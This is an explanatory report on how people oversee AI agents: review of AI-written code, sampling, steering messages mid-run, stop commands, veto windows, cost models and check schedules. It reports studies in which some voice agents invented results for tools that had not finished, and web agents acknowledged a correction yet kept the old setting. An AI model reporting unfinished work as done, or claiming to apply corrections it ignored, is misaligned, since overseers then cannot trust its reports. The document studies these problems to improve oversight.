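Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. Some changes need no comment, so a silent approval may still have been careful. But the typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, so reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving it without comment.

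The company also let more changes skip human review. Among changes that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The overall delay returned closer to its earlier level because fewer changes went through that review.

Other evidence suggests this company isn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests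 written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning new pull requests that remove an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. If weaker review were letting many more bad changes through, we might expect the company to revert more of them. The merge rate also stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%.

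The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because it depends on the review. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. Reverts are more informative because they happen after someone has found a problem. He and colleagues claim only that a stable share of reverts is evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures.

The number of reverts can rise even when their share of pull requests doesn't. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. The share of reverts fell, but the company still had more bad changes to reverse.

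Reverts also count only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to reverse. They miss undiscovered security holes, code that works but will be difficult to change next year, and mistakes that a developer repaired with a new change instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. After allowing for how busy developers were, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the data didn't show whether a fix concerned the same code.

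The lost human reviews may still have been useful, because automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught some of the same mistakes. Removing human review from a random selection of changes would have been the best way to find out, but the company didn't do that.

### Sampling

If people can't read everything, they can read a sample. Suppose the clerk checks each refund with probability s and recognises a bad one with probability d. The chance of finding at least one of k bad refunds is then

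1 − (1 − s × d)^k.

If ten refunds are bad and the clerk checks one refund in ten, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad refund, assuming she recognises every one she sees. If she recognised only 13 in 24, like the participants who checked Magentic-UI's answers, the chance would be about 43%, and on average she would find about one bad refund in twenty. Sampling can therefore alert the shop to a common problem, but it corrects few individual cases.

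A random sample also lets the shop estimate the error rate, as long as it allows for errors the clerk misses. Checking the largest refunds and those to new cards would probably find more expensive mistakes, but the shop would learn little about the remaining refunds, so it could reasonably do both. For software, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review and monitoring which code people no longer read. Otherwise, changes may escape review simply because they arrived when the reviewers were busy.

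### Using corrections in later runs

A correction can also improve future work. WorkOS recommends treating people's corrections as training data so that a system adapts to an organisation's preferences. More simply, a shop can add a rule to the agent's instructions. If the clerk finds that the agent has been refunding kettles bought elsewhere, the manager can add a rule requiring an order number. The correction then becomes input before the start of the next run, though it doesn't reverse refunds already sent.

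Approval without comment is harder to learn from. If a system treats every approved output as a good example, it will also learn from errors that the reviewer missed. At the software company, such an approval could mean that the reviewer studied the change and found no fault, or that they hurried because they had 30 more to review. Edits are ambiguous too, since a clerk may rewrite an email because it is false or because she dislikes exclamation marks. Asking her to record the reason would distinguish the two, but it would add a few seconds to each correction.

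## Feedback while the agent keeps working

A clerk who checks yesterday's refunds can improve the agent's next run, but she can't change the one that has finished. To change a run in progress, she has to get a message to the agent while it works. With parallel feedback, the agent doesn't pause for her, so it may have moved past the step she is commenting on by the time it receives her message.

### How a message reaches a working agent

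Suppose the clerk is watching the agent's steps live on a dashboard and sees that it has looked up only one of the customer's two kettles. She types "check both". The harness typically queues her message and adds it to the model's input when the current step ends, before the model chooses the next one. The model may then change its plan, try to undo something it has done, or carry on.

Crawford, Duffy and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of this route in *BMW Agents*. Their framework runs agents in a loop of thought, action and observation (normally the result of a tool call). They call feedback "intentional" when the agent requests it from a person, which may mean pausing the run. They call it "incidental" when a person monitoring the work thinks it is going wrong and sends an unsolicited message. The loop has no natural place for such a message, so the framework presents it as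 an observation, which the agent can use in the next iteration. Only incidental feedback is parallel, because the agent asks for intentional feedback at a pause point.

Many current products accept messages during a run, but they differ in when the agent reads them. According to the *Steering queue* guide for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a new message goes into the current run by default but doesn't interrupt a tool call that has already started. If the model has requested several tool calls together, OpenClaw runs them all before checking for messages. In the shop, if the model had requested the refund and the email together, a correction that arrived during the refund wouldn't stop the email.

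Other products separate steering, which puts a message into the current turn, from queueing, which saves it until the turn ends. GitHub's *steering and queueing* describes both for developers who build on its Copilot agent, while the command-line version of Copilot treats anything the user types during a task as steering. Replit's *message queue* lets the user choose between the two. The agent works through queued messages automatically only while the user has the project editor open, so a programmer who queues a correction and closes her laptop may find the next day that the agent hasn't read it.

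LangChain's *double texting* lists four ways to handle a second message that arrives during a run: reject it, process it after the run ends, halt the first run and start the second, or revert the first run and start again with the new message. The default is to process it after the run ends, so if the clerk typed "don't refund her" during the run, the agent would read it after sending the refund.

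A feature labeled "Steer" may not redirect an agent while it is working. In a forum post, *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user of OpenAI's Codex app reports sending "go" five times through the feature during a turn. Each message took effect only after that turn had finished. A developer's note on Codex's terminal version, copied in *Agent IDE*, says that Enter sends a message immediately and Tab queues it. The app may differ from the terminal, and one user's experience may not be typical, so a company that relies on steering should send a harmless correction during a long run and see when the agent acts on it.

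### Advice, corrections, stops and vetoes

People can give four kinds of feedback during a run, which differ in what makes the feedback take effect.

| Form | In the shop | What puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "She's a regular customer" | The model, if it uses the information |
| Correction of course | "You have the wrong order" | The model, if it complies |
| Stop command | Clerk presses stop | The harness |
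| Veto window | Clerk cancels a refund due to go out in ten minutes | The software holding the refund |

Advice adds information, while a correction means some of the agent's work is wrong. A correction is harder to use because the agent also has to work out which earlier steps depended on the mistake. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, makes a similar distinction. It counts a message as pushback if the person says the agent got something wrong, stops it before it finishes, or changes the approach because of what it did. Giving the agent information it couldn't have had doesn't count.

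A stop command works whether or not the model follows instructions, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The interruption prevented further commands, but anything the agent had already installed would still be there. A stop can also leave a task half done. If the clerk stops the shop's agent after it closes the order but before it pays the refund, she has to finish or reverse the work herself.

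With a veto window, the clerk's "cancel" must go directly to the software holding the refund. If it goes into the agent's message queue, the ten minutes may run out before the model reads it.

A text box doesn't guarantee much control. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines steerability as an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout a task, and judges it "weakly supported" in current coding agents. It argues that agents should identify the points where the work could go in different directions and show those choices to the user. The shop's agent might show that it is about to choose between a refund and a replacement kettle. The clerk could then steer it before it chose, instead of inferring the choice afterward from a list of finished steps.

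### WorkOS's own example

WorkOS's example of parallel feedback is an agent that issues payment cards. The agent runs on Cloudflare's Agents SDK and uses Knock, a messaging service. *Building an AI Agent that puts humans in the loop with Knock* (Bell, 2025) explains how it works.

1. A customer asks for a card, and the model calls the tool that issues one.
2. The developer has wrapped this tool in a function that requires human input. Instead of issuing the card, the function has Knock send an administrator a message with links to approve or reject the request.
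3. The tool call is now deferred. The administrator can answer at any time, and no process has to sit waiting.
4. When the administrator clicks "approve", Knock sends the answer back with the details of the original tool call. The program uses the customer's identity to find the right agent.
5. The program carries out the stored call, which issues the card. The model then writes a message to tell the customer.

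WorkOS describes an agent that proceeds while people use a dashboard for "optional approval or revision". Bell's code requires approval, because no card exists until the administrator clicks a link. The links also offer no way to revise the request. Bell presents the pattern as requiring a person's input before the agent can continue.

The card is therefore under blocking control, even though the agent's process is free. For preventing mistakes, this deferred tool call belongs with approvals.

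Deferring a call saves time only if the agent has other steps that don't depend on it. Bell's agent has little to do except issue the card, so the customer waits as long as she would with an ordinary pause. The shop's agent could look for a replacement kettle while the refund is on hold, but it couldn't truthfully email the customer that the money had been sent.

The harness must also make clear to the model that the call is pending, or the agent may tell the customer that her refund has gone through. The developer must plan for refusals too. In Bell's main code sample, clicking "reject" leaves the customer with no card and no explanation.

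### The race between feedback and effect

The agent keeps working while a person prepares advice, a correction or a stop command, so the person has to be fast enough. Suppose an agent acts every 5 seconds and a person needs 60 seconds to notice a mistake and write a message. The agent will take 12 more actions in that time. If it is applying the wrong refund policy to 200 orders, one per action, the correction still saves about 188 of them. If its next action is to email the wrong customer, the correction arrives 55 seconds too late. Parallel feedback is much better at limiting a mistake that builds up over many actions than at preventing one that happens in a single step.

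Let q be the chance that feedback arrives before the effect, assuming that the person notices the mistake and responds. In symbols,

q = P(N + W + D < E),

where N is the time the person takes to notice the mistake, W the time to write a message or press a button, D the delay before the message reaches the agent or the harness, and E the time until the effect. The chance of preventing the mistake is then q multiplied by the chance that the person notices it at all.

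For illustration, suppose a written correction takes between 20 and 100 seconds in total, with every time in that range equally likely, and pressing stop takes between 5 and 25 seconds. This gives the following values of q:

| Time until the effect | Written correction | Stop button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 15 seconds | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 seconds | 0.125 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | 1 |
| 120 seconds | 1 | 1 |

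Slowing the agent down raises q but makes the run longer. A run of 100 steps takes a little over eight minutes at 5 seconds a step, and an hour and 40 minutes at 60 seconds a step. Delaying only the risky effects adds less time. If the harness holds each outgoing email for two minutes, the clerk has time to write a correction, and the agent can carry on with anything that doesn't depend on the email. An alert can also help the clerk notice a problem sooner, although people will start to ignore alerts if most are false alarms. Showing the next five steps would give the clerk about 25 more seconds without slowing the agent, as long as the agent keeps to those steps.

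A veto window only helps if it is long enough for the person who has to respond. If the window is ten minutes and a clerk checks her messages once an hour, she will see only about one in six refunds in time to stop them. The rest will go out without a decision from her.

Real runs are often too short for parallel feedback. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. In more than half of turns, a person who needed 60 seconds to respond would still be writing when Claude stopped, and would end up reviewing finished work. But by January 2026 the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes, which leaves plenty of time to correct the agent's course. At one action every 5 seconds, a 45-minute turn would include 540 actions.

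### Feedback about a state the agent has left

A message that arrives in time may still refer to work the agent has moved on from. The clerk might read step 20 and write "use the other address" while the agent moves on to step 32 and a different customer. The agent could then apply a good correction to the wrong email. The harness could reduce this risk by labeling the clerk's message with the step she was looking at.

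An agent can keep acting on old assumptions even after the user sends a clear message. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes. The opening request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message corrected it. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in the same city. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the times.

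When a message added a missing detail 60% of the way through the run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Zou and colleagues conclude that interruptions remain difficult for powerful models. However, the comparison runs never got the missing detail. Without runs that had the full request from the start, we can't tell how many tasks failed because of the interruption and how many were simply too hard.

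The study also doesn't test the race, because the researchers inserted each message at a set point and the agent did nothing while the user was "typing". Its claim that weaker models cope worse with late messages rests on doubtful data, because the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four positions tested, which looks like a copying error.

Voice agents have a related problem. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user gave five commercial voice agents five requests each, then changed the requests while the agents' tools were running. Each agent had 20 conversations per condition. The table shows how often the agents reported every result they should have, averaged over the five agents.

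| Change during the run | All required results reported |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| User withdraws a request | 74% |
| User asks for one result first | 68% |
| User adds a request | 59% |

After an added request, the agents reported the new result in at least 75% of conversations but often left out one of the earlier results. Completion may have fallen partly because they had six results to report instead of five. The highest completion rate in the abstract is only 55%, although the agent with that score reached 75% to 80% on each kind of change. The 55% probably counts only the scenarios in which it completed all three kinds of change.

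When the user withdrew a request, GPT Live 1.0 failed to drop the unwanted result in 60% of conversations. When the user changed a request, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes invented results for tools that hadn't finished. The same mistake would be serious with a deferred refund, since the agent might announce a payment that the clerk was about to refuse.

The agents stopped talking quickly when the user interrupted, taking about 1 to 2.5 seconds on average. Their instructions were to resume an interrupted report, but on average they did so only 74% of the time after a request to pause and 49% after a follow-up question. A user who interrupts just to ask a question may therefore lose the rest of the report.

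An agent also has to account for what changed during the interruption. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this in agents that move through physical spaces. An errand added mid-route leaves the agent in a different place, and it has to continue its original route from there.

### Working without taking turns

People seem to like being able to step in at any time. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace that a person and an agent can use at the same time. It notifies the agent when the shared work changes, a message arrives, or nothing has happened for a while. They compared this with a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns. Twenty professionals tried both versions for travel planning, and another 20 did so for data analysis.

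In each group, 70% preferred working without turns. For travel planning, average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of five, while the quality score rose only from 0.81 to 0.84 out of one. The turn-taking version locked people out of the workspace during the agent's turn, which is more restrictive than pausing only for a risky action, so the experiment doesn't show that parallel feedback is better than a well-placed pause. It also didn't measure how many harmful actions people prevented.

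In the same project, 65% of 150 sessions with real users had communication failures, such as the agent summarizing its work poorly or not reporting its progress. In 40% of the sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by treating each request as if nothing had come before it. In sessions with simulated users, agents failed most often because they ignored messages.

These agents used 2024 models, and newer ones may ignore fewer messages. The failures in the two 2026 benchmarks are less obvious. The voice agent answers the new request but forgets an old one. The web agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old address in the form, and a user who sees "Got it, starting from Randyland" has little reason to check the map.

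The design of the harness also matters. In simulated travel planning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a plan within 30 steps in 99% of runs when it worked alone. This fell to 68% when it could exchange messages with the user, though the plans it did deliver scored higher. When the harness made the model first decide whether to act, write a message or wait, it delivered a plan in 94% of runs, and those plans scored higher still.

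Between 21% and 32% of real users' actions were made directly on the workspace, such as editing the document themselves, rather than through messages. For a small correction, a direct edit can be safer than a message because it doesn't depend on the agent interpreting a request. The agent still has to detect the edit, or it may overwrite the correction.

### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that experienced users use full automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead monitor the work and step in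 when necessary.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may give Claude longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt. The two rates are also separate averages, so they don't show that people interrupt more in the sessions they have set to automatic approval. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. They may have read those turns carefully and found nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching.

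Many interruptions aren't about mistakes, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. In only 5% did the user change the requirements during the task.

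Although people could step in at any time, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than they interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Some of its questions may have been unnecessary, so this doesn't prove that the pauses were more useful.

### Keeping watch over one agent or several

Parallel feedback depends on someone watching. People who monitor a screen for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. With an approval prompt, the clerk at least knows when to look, though Anthropic's testers still approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A live list of steps gives no such signal, and if the clerk leaves her desk, the agent carries on and she may never see an important step.

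The clerk's ability to help also depends on what she sees. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) recommends showing people the agent's observable actions instead of its own account of them, with an overview they can expand for details. It also recommends letting users change a single action, see what the change affects later on, and keep the work they have already checked. These are design goals, and the clerk would still have to spot the bad action.

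Supervising several agents makes it harder to step in quickly. Suppose the clerk supervises five, looking at each for 20 seconds in turn. Each agent then goes unwatched for 80 seconds at a time, long enough to take 16 actions. If an agent makes a mistake at a random moment, the rotation delays her chance to notice it by 32 seconds on average. If she then needs her usual 60 seconds, the agent takes about 18 actions after the mistake instead of 12. This optimistically assumes that she understands each agent's situation as soon as she looks at it.

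The evidence on supervising several agents is limited. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people supervised three tasks at once and missed many errors, but the cause could have been divided attention or task difficulty. With several agents, a person can also correct the wrong one. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that lets the user message a selected agent while it runs, including one of several working in parallel. If two of the shop's agents are handling cracked kettles, a clerk in a hurry could easily send "refund only one" to the wrong agent.

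Alerts would let the clerk do other work and return when an agent reached a large refund or an unusual request. But if an alert appeared five seconds before the refund went out, she would have no time to act on it, so the harness would also have to hold the refund.

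## Preventing against correcting errors: a worked comparison

Holding a payment until a clerk checks it can stop a mistake, but it also delays every correct payment. If the shop could easily get the money back, it might do better to pay at once and check later. A small cost model, made up for illustration, can compare the two approaches. Its numbers are invented, except for one detection rate from Anthropic's test.

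### What each timing saves

Suppose the shop's agent also pays suppliers. Let

- p be the chance that a payment goes wrong,
- H the harm if it does, in dollars,
- d the share of wrong payments that a reviewer detects,
- r the share of the harm that a later correction recovers, and
- q the chance that feedback during the run arrives before the effect.

Without review, the shop loses an average of pH per payment, which is $100 when p = 0.02 and H = $5,000. The table shows how much of this loss each kind of review avoids when d = 0.6 and q = 0.5.

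| Timing | Harm avoided | If r = 0.9 | If r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the payment | pHd | $60 | $60 |
| Parallel feedback | pHd[q + (1 − q)r] | $57 | $33 |
| Review after the payment | pHdr | $54 | $6 |

The formula for parallel feedback has two parts because the clerk prevents all the harm if her message arrives in time, but recovers only a share r of it if the message is late. Reviewing a draft before its release counts as a pause here.

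The pause is worth only $6 more than a check the next day if the bank usually returns misdirected payments, but $54 more if it rarely does.

This assumes that the clerk is equally attentive at every timing. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw at a pause. At that detection rate (d = 0.136), the pause avoids $13.60, while a careful review afterwards (d = 0.6) avoids $54 when most of the money is recoverable. Inattention can therefore cancel the advantage of prevention. But when r = 0.1, the careful review avoids only $6, less than even the inattentive pause. In general, the pause avoids more harm when its detection rate is higher than the later review's detection rate multiplied by r. With rates of 13.6% and 60%, the pause avoids more harm only if a later correction would recover less than about 23% of it.

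Input before the start works differently because it lowers p. If a rule that payments may go only to known accounts halves p to 0.01, it saves $50 per payment before anyone reviews anything. A pause with d = 0.6 would then save another $30 instead of $60. Together they save $80 rather than $110, because each reduces what the other saves.

### Subtracting the costs

Review takes a person's time, and a pause also delays the payment. Suppose a review costs $2 of the clerk's time and a late payment costs the shop a $10 discount. When r = 0.9, the pause is worth $60 − $2 − $10 = $48, and the later review is worth $54 − $2 = $52. The later review is worth more whenever the delay costs over $6. When r = 0.1, the delay would have to cost over $54.

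By the same arithmetic, small refunds are not worth reviewing. With p = 0.02 and H = $80, a pause with d = 0.6 avoids 96 cents of harm, less than half of what the review costs.

*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) points out that when agents work faster, human involvement causes a greater delay relative to letting them carry on, even if it takes the same number of minutes. A ten-minute approval adds little to a task that takes a day, but it triples the length of a five-minute run. The harm from a wrong payment doesn't shrink when the agent gets faster, though, so the comparison in dollars changes only if the shop loses something by waiting.

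### What the model assumes

The model treats payments as separate events and assumes that a reviewer who detects a mistake always stops it or starts a correction. It ignores the cost of refusing good payments. It also uses averages, so it treats ten losses of $500 the same as one loss of $5,000. A shop that couldn't survive a $50,000 mistake should pay more to prevent it than pH suggests.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that d doesn't depend on timing. Patil and colleagues argue that results are easier to judge than proposals, which would make d higher after the effect. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers a rare comparison of live and later judgement on the same mistakes, although its reviewers were AI models, not people. The researchers simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails, and collected 62 failed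 runs.

In one condition, the reviewing model had the full record of the run, including the fact that it had failed, and chose one action to replace. In the other, it followed the run as it unfolded and saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out. It could replace one of these actions, but without access to the run's outcome. The researchers restored the simulated shop to the moment before the chosen step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue. They scored each reviewer by how much the replacement raised the agent's success rate compared with repeating the original action.

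GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it reviewed afterwards and by 30.6 when it reviewed live. In live runs it tended to step in too early, typically by making the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing that something was wrong, unlike the clerk checking yesterday's payments. They also had a perfect undo, as if r were 1, so the experiment provides some evidence about finding mistakes at different times but none about repairing them.

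False alarms mattered little in this setting. GPT-6 Luna stepped in on eight of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, but the agents still completed the tasks. A false alarm could do more damage elsewhere, such as when a clerk wrongly refuses a supplier's payment.

A company can measure its own d. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests that reviewers see and counting how many they catch. If the shop planted 40 wrong payments over a few months and the clerk caught ten, it could use a rough estimate of 25% in the formulas instead of assuming 60%. The paper also recommends a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

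### Mistakes that spoil later steps

In a run of many steps, the harm from a mistake also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can reuse an early error, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, as if it were correct. The later work is then internally consistent but wrong. If the shop's agent opens the wrong order at the second step, it may refund the wrong amount, email the wrong customer and reserve the wrong replacement without making another mistake.

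The usual way to estimate how errors build up is to assume that each step succeeds with the same probability s, independently of the others, so the chance of completing n steps without an error is sⁿ. An agent that gets 90% of steps right has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error, while one that gets 99% right has about a 90% chance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this assumption to show that small improvements per step can allow much longer tasks. An agent has an even chance of completing about seven steps without an error at 90% per step, and about 69 steps at 99%.

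Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that accuracy changes during a task and that models may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes independent errors as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

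Agents also vary in how well they recover from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two collections of tool-using tasks, with a larger model judging each step. Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps and fixed every error in about 14% of the runs that contained any. Assuming that errors always carry forward is therefore slightly too pessimistic for a model like this one. Stronger models may recover more often.

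### A model of how often to check

If errors carry forward, checking early saves work, but each check takes time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for the schedule that minimises the expected time to finish a task correctly. Their model follows a sequence they saw when people supervised agents:

1. The user confirms whether the work so far is right.
2. If it is wrong, the user diagnoses the problem by going through the steps since the last check, in order, until she finds the first wrong one.
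3. The user corrects that step by telling the agent what to do.
4. The agent redoes that step and everything after it.

In the model, each step has a known chance of success, and once a step goes wrong, every later state is wrong until the user steps in. The user always recognises an error when she checks.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let T(i, j) be the expected time from there to the end of the task, and V(i) the shortest expected time that any choice of next check can achieve. If confirming takes time C, diagnosing one step takes D, correcting takes K and redoing one step takes R, then

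T(i, j) = C + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps between the checks are right, and F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one.

In words, the user spends time confirming whether or not the work is right. If it is right, she continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, she inspects the steps up to m and corrects step m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The user then continues from step m − 1, the last step known to be right, because the redone steps might be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues let all the times and success rates vary from step to step. They leave out the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same time under every schedule.

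A computer can solve this backwards using dynamic programming. V is zero once the task is finished and verified, because no time remains. The program then works out the best next check from the second-to-last step, then from the step before that, and so on back to the start.

### Two steps worked through

A two-step task is enough to show the trade-off. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.8, confirming and diagnosing a step each take one minute, and redoing a step takes R minutes. This example omits correction time because it doesn't affect which schedule is best.

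Suppose first that step 1 is already verified. The user confirms step 2, and with probability 0.2 it is wrong, so she diagnoses it, the agent redoes it, and she checks again. If x is the expected time, then

x = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + R + x), so x = 1.5 + 0.25R.

Checking after each step means going through this twice, once for each step, which takes 3 + 0.5R.

If the user checks only at the end, there are two ways to fail. With probability 0.2, step 1 is wrong. She finds this after inspecting one step, but the agent has to redo both, and she is back at the start. With probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong. She then inspects both steps, the agent redoes one, and only step 2 remains to be verified, which takes x. If y is the expected time, then

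y = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2R + y) + 0.16 × (2 + R + x), so y = 2.2 + 0.75R.

| Time to redo a step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.5 minutes | 2.95 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 5.95 minutes |

The two schedules take the same time when redoing a step takes 3.2 minutes. Below that, the extra checks take more time than they save. A faster agent lowers R, so if it makes just as many mistakes, checking partway through saves less time.

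Reliability has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which confirming took ten seconds, diagnosing a step took three, and redoing it took ten. When each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule put a check after nearly every step. At 99%, the best schedule had a single check at the end. When only four steps in the middle were unreliable, the checks clustered around those steps.

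### What the two studies found

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, including travel planning, shopping and the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most followed the confirm, diagnose, correct and redo sequence, but in five of the 40 trials participants failed to identify an error. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, people saw that something was wrong with the result but couldn't find the first mistake.

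The main experiment compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised simulated agents, so the researchers could set how long each step took and where each error occurred. The tasks were filling a shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12, and playing Overcooked in 16.

With the model's schedule, participants finished in 228.9 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 264.7 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. They spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% quicker because there was less to look through. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

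The saving depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

The average therefore depends on which errors the researchers chose to include. Each participant had one trial without an error and six with one, three under each schedule. The comparison seems to use only the six trials with an error. But at the step success rates that Zhou and colleagues used to set the schedules, agents would finish about a third of these tasks without any error, and an extra check only adds time to those runs. Including such runs in proportion would have reduced the saving. However, a real agent might make several mistakes in a run, which would make early checks more useful.

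The reported timings also seem inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues say that a session took about 15 minutes, but seven trials of roughly four minutes each would take nearly half an hour. Participants may not have sat through all of the agent's execution, which made up 78% of the average task time. People who had to wait for it might have felt differently about the checks.

The experiment also tested only two schedules, so it doesn't show that people prefer the model's schedule to a simple rule such as checking halfway. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with randomly placed checks, and it did slightly better than the best random rate. The simulation used the same assumptions as the model, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how people behave.

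### Asking about a single action

The idea of weighing an interruption against a possible mistake is much older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a meeting, then chose whether to act, ask or do nothing.

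Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Suppose the utilities are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Choice | User wants the meeting | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants the meeting is p(G), the expected utility of acting is p(G), that of asking is 0.8 + 0.1p(G), and that of doing nothing is 1 − 0.6p(G). The program should therefore do nothing when p(G) is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and act when it is higher. Asking is more annoying when the user is busy. If this lowers both utilities for asking by 0.1, the program should ask only when p(G) is between about 43% and 78%.

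The cost model for payments follows the same logic, with dollars in place of utilities. Horvitz's version explicitly includes the burden of bothering people, which the model of Zhou and colleagues includes only as time spent confirming. LookOut also learned when to offer help, waiting longer after the user opened a long message than after a short one. But Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time, so unlike the model of Zhou and colleagues, it doesn't account for how skipping a check now will make a later diagnosis longer.

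### Inspecting machines and production lines

Engineers faced that problem of sequence when they scheduled inspections of machines. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, describe the best-known model, by Barlow and colleagues, in which a machine can fail without anyone noticing until an inspection. Each inspection costs c, and each hour of undetected failure costs k. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour and inspections come every τ hours, a failure typically goes unnoticed for half an interval. The cost per hour is then roughly

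c/τ + kλτ/2,

which is lowest when τ = √(2c/(kλ)). Suppose a check on the shop's agent costs $2, an undetected fault costs $10 an hour, and a fault arises about once in 50 hours. The shop should then check about every four and a half hours. If the fault cost four times as much, it should check twice as often.

Production lines are even closer to an agent's run, because a product passes through ordered stages and may pick up a defect at any of them. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) used dynamic programming to decide where to inspect. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) covers a series of manufacturing stages followed by a final inspection, much like the agent's steps and final check. It found that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan at each stage is to inspect all of a batch or none of it.

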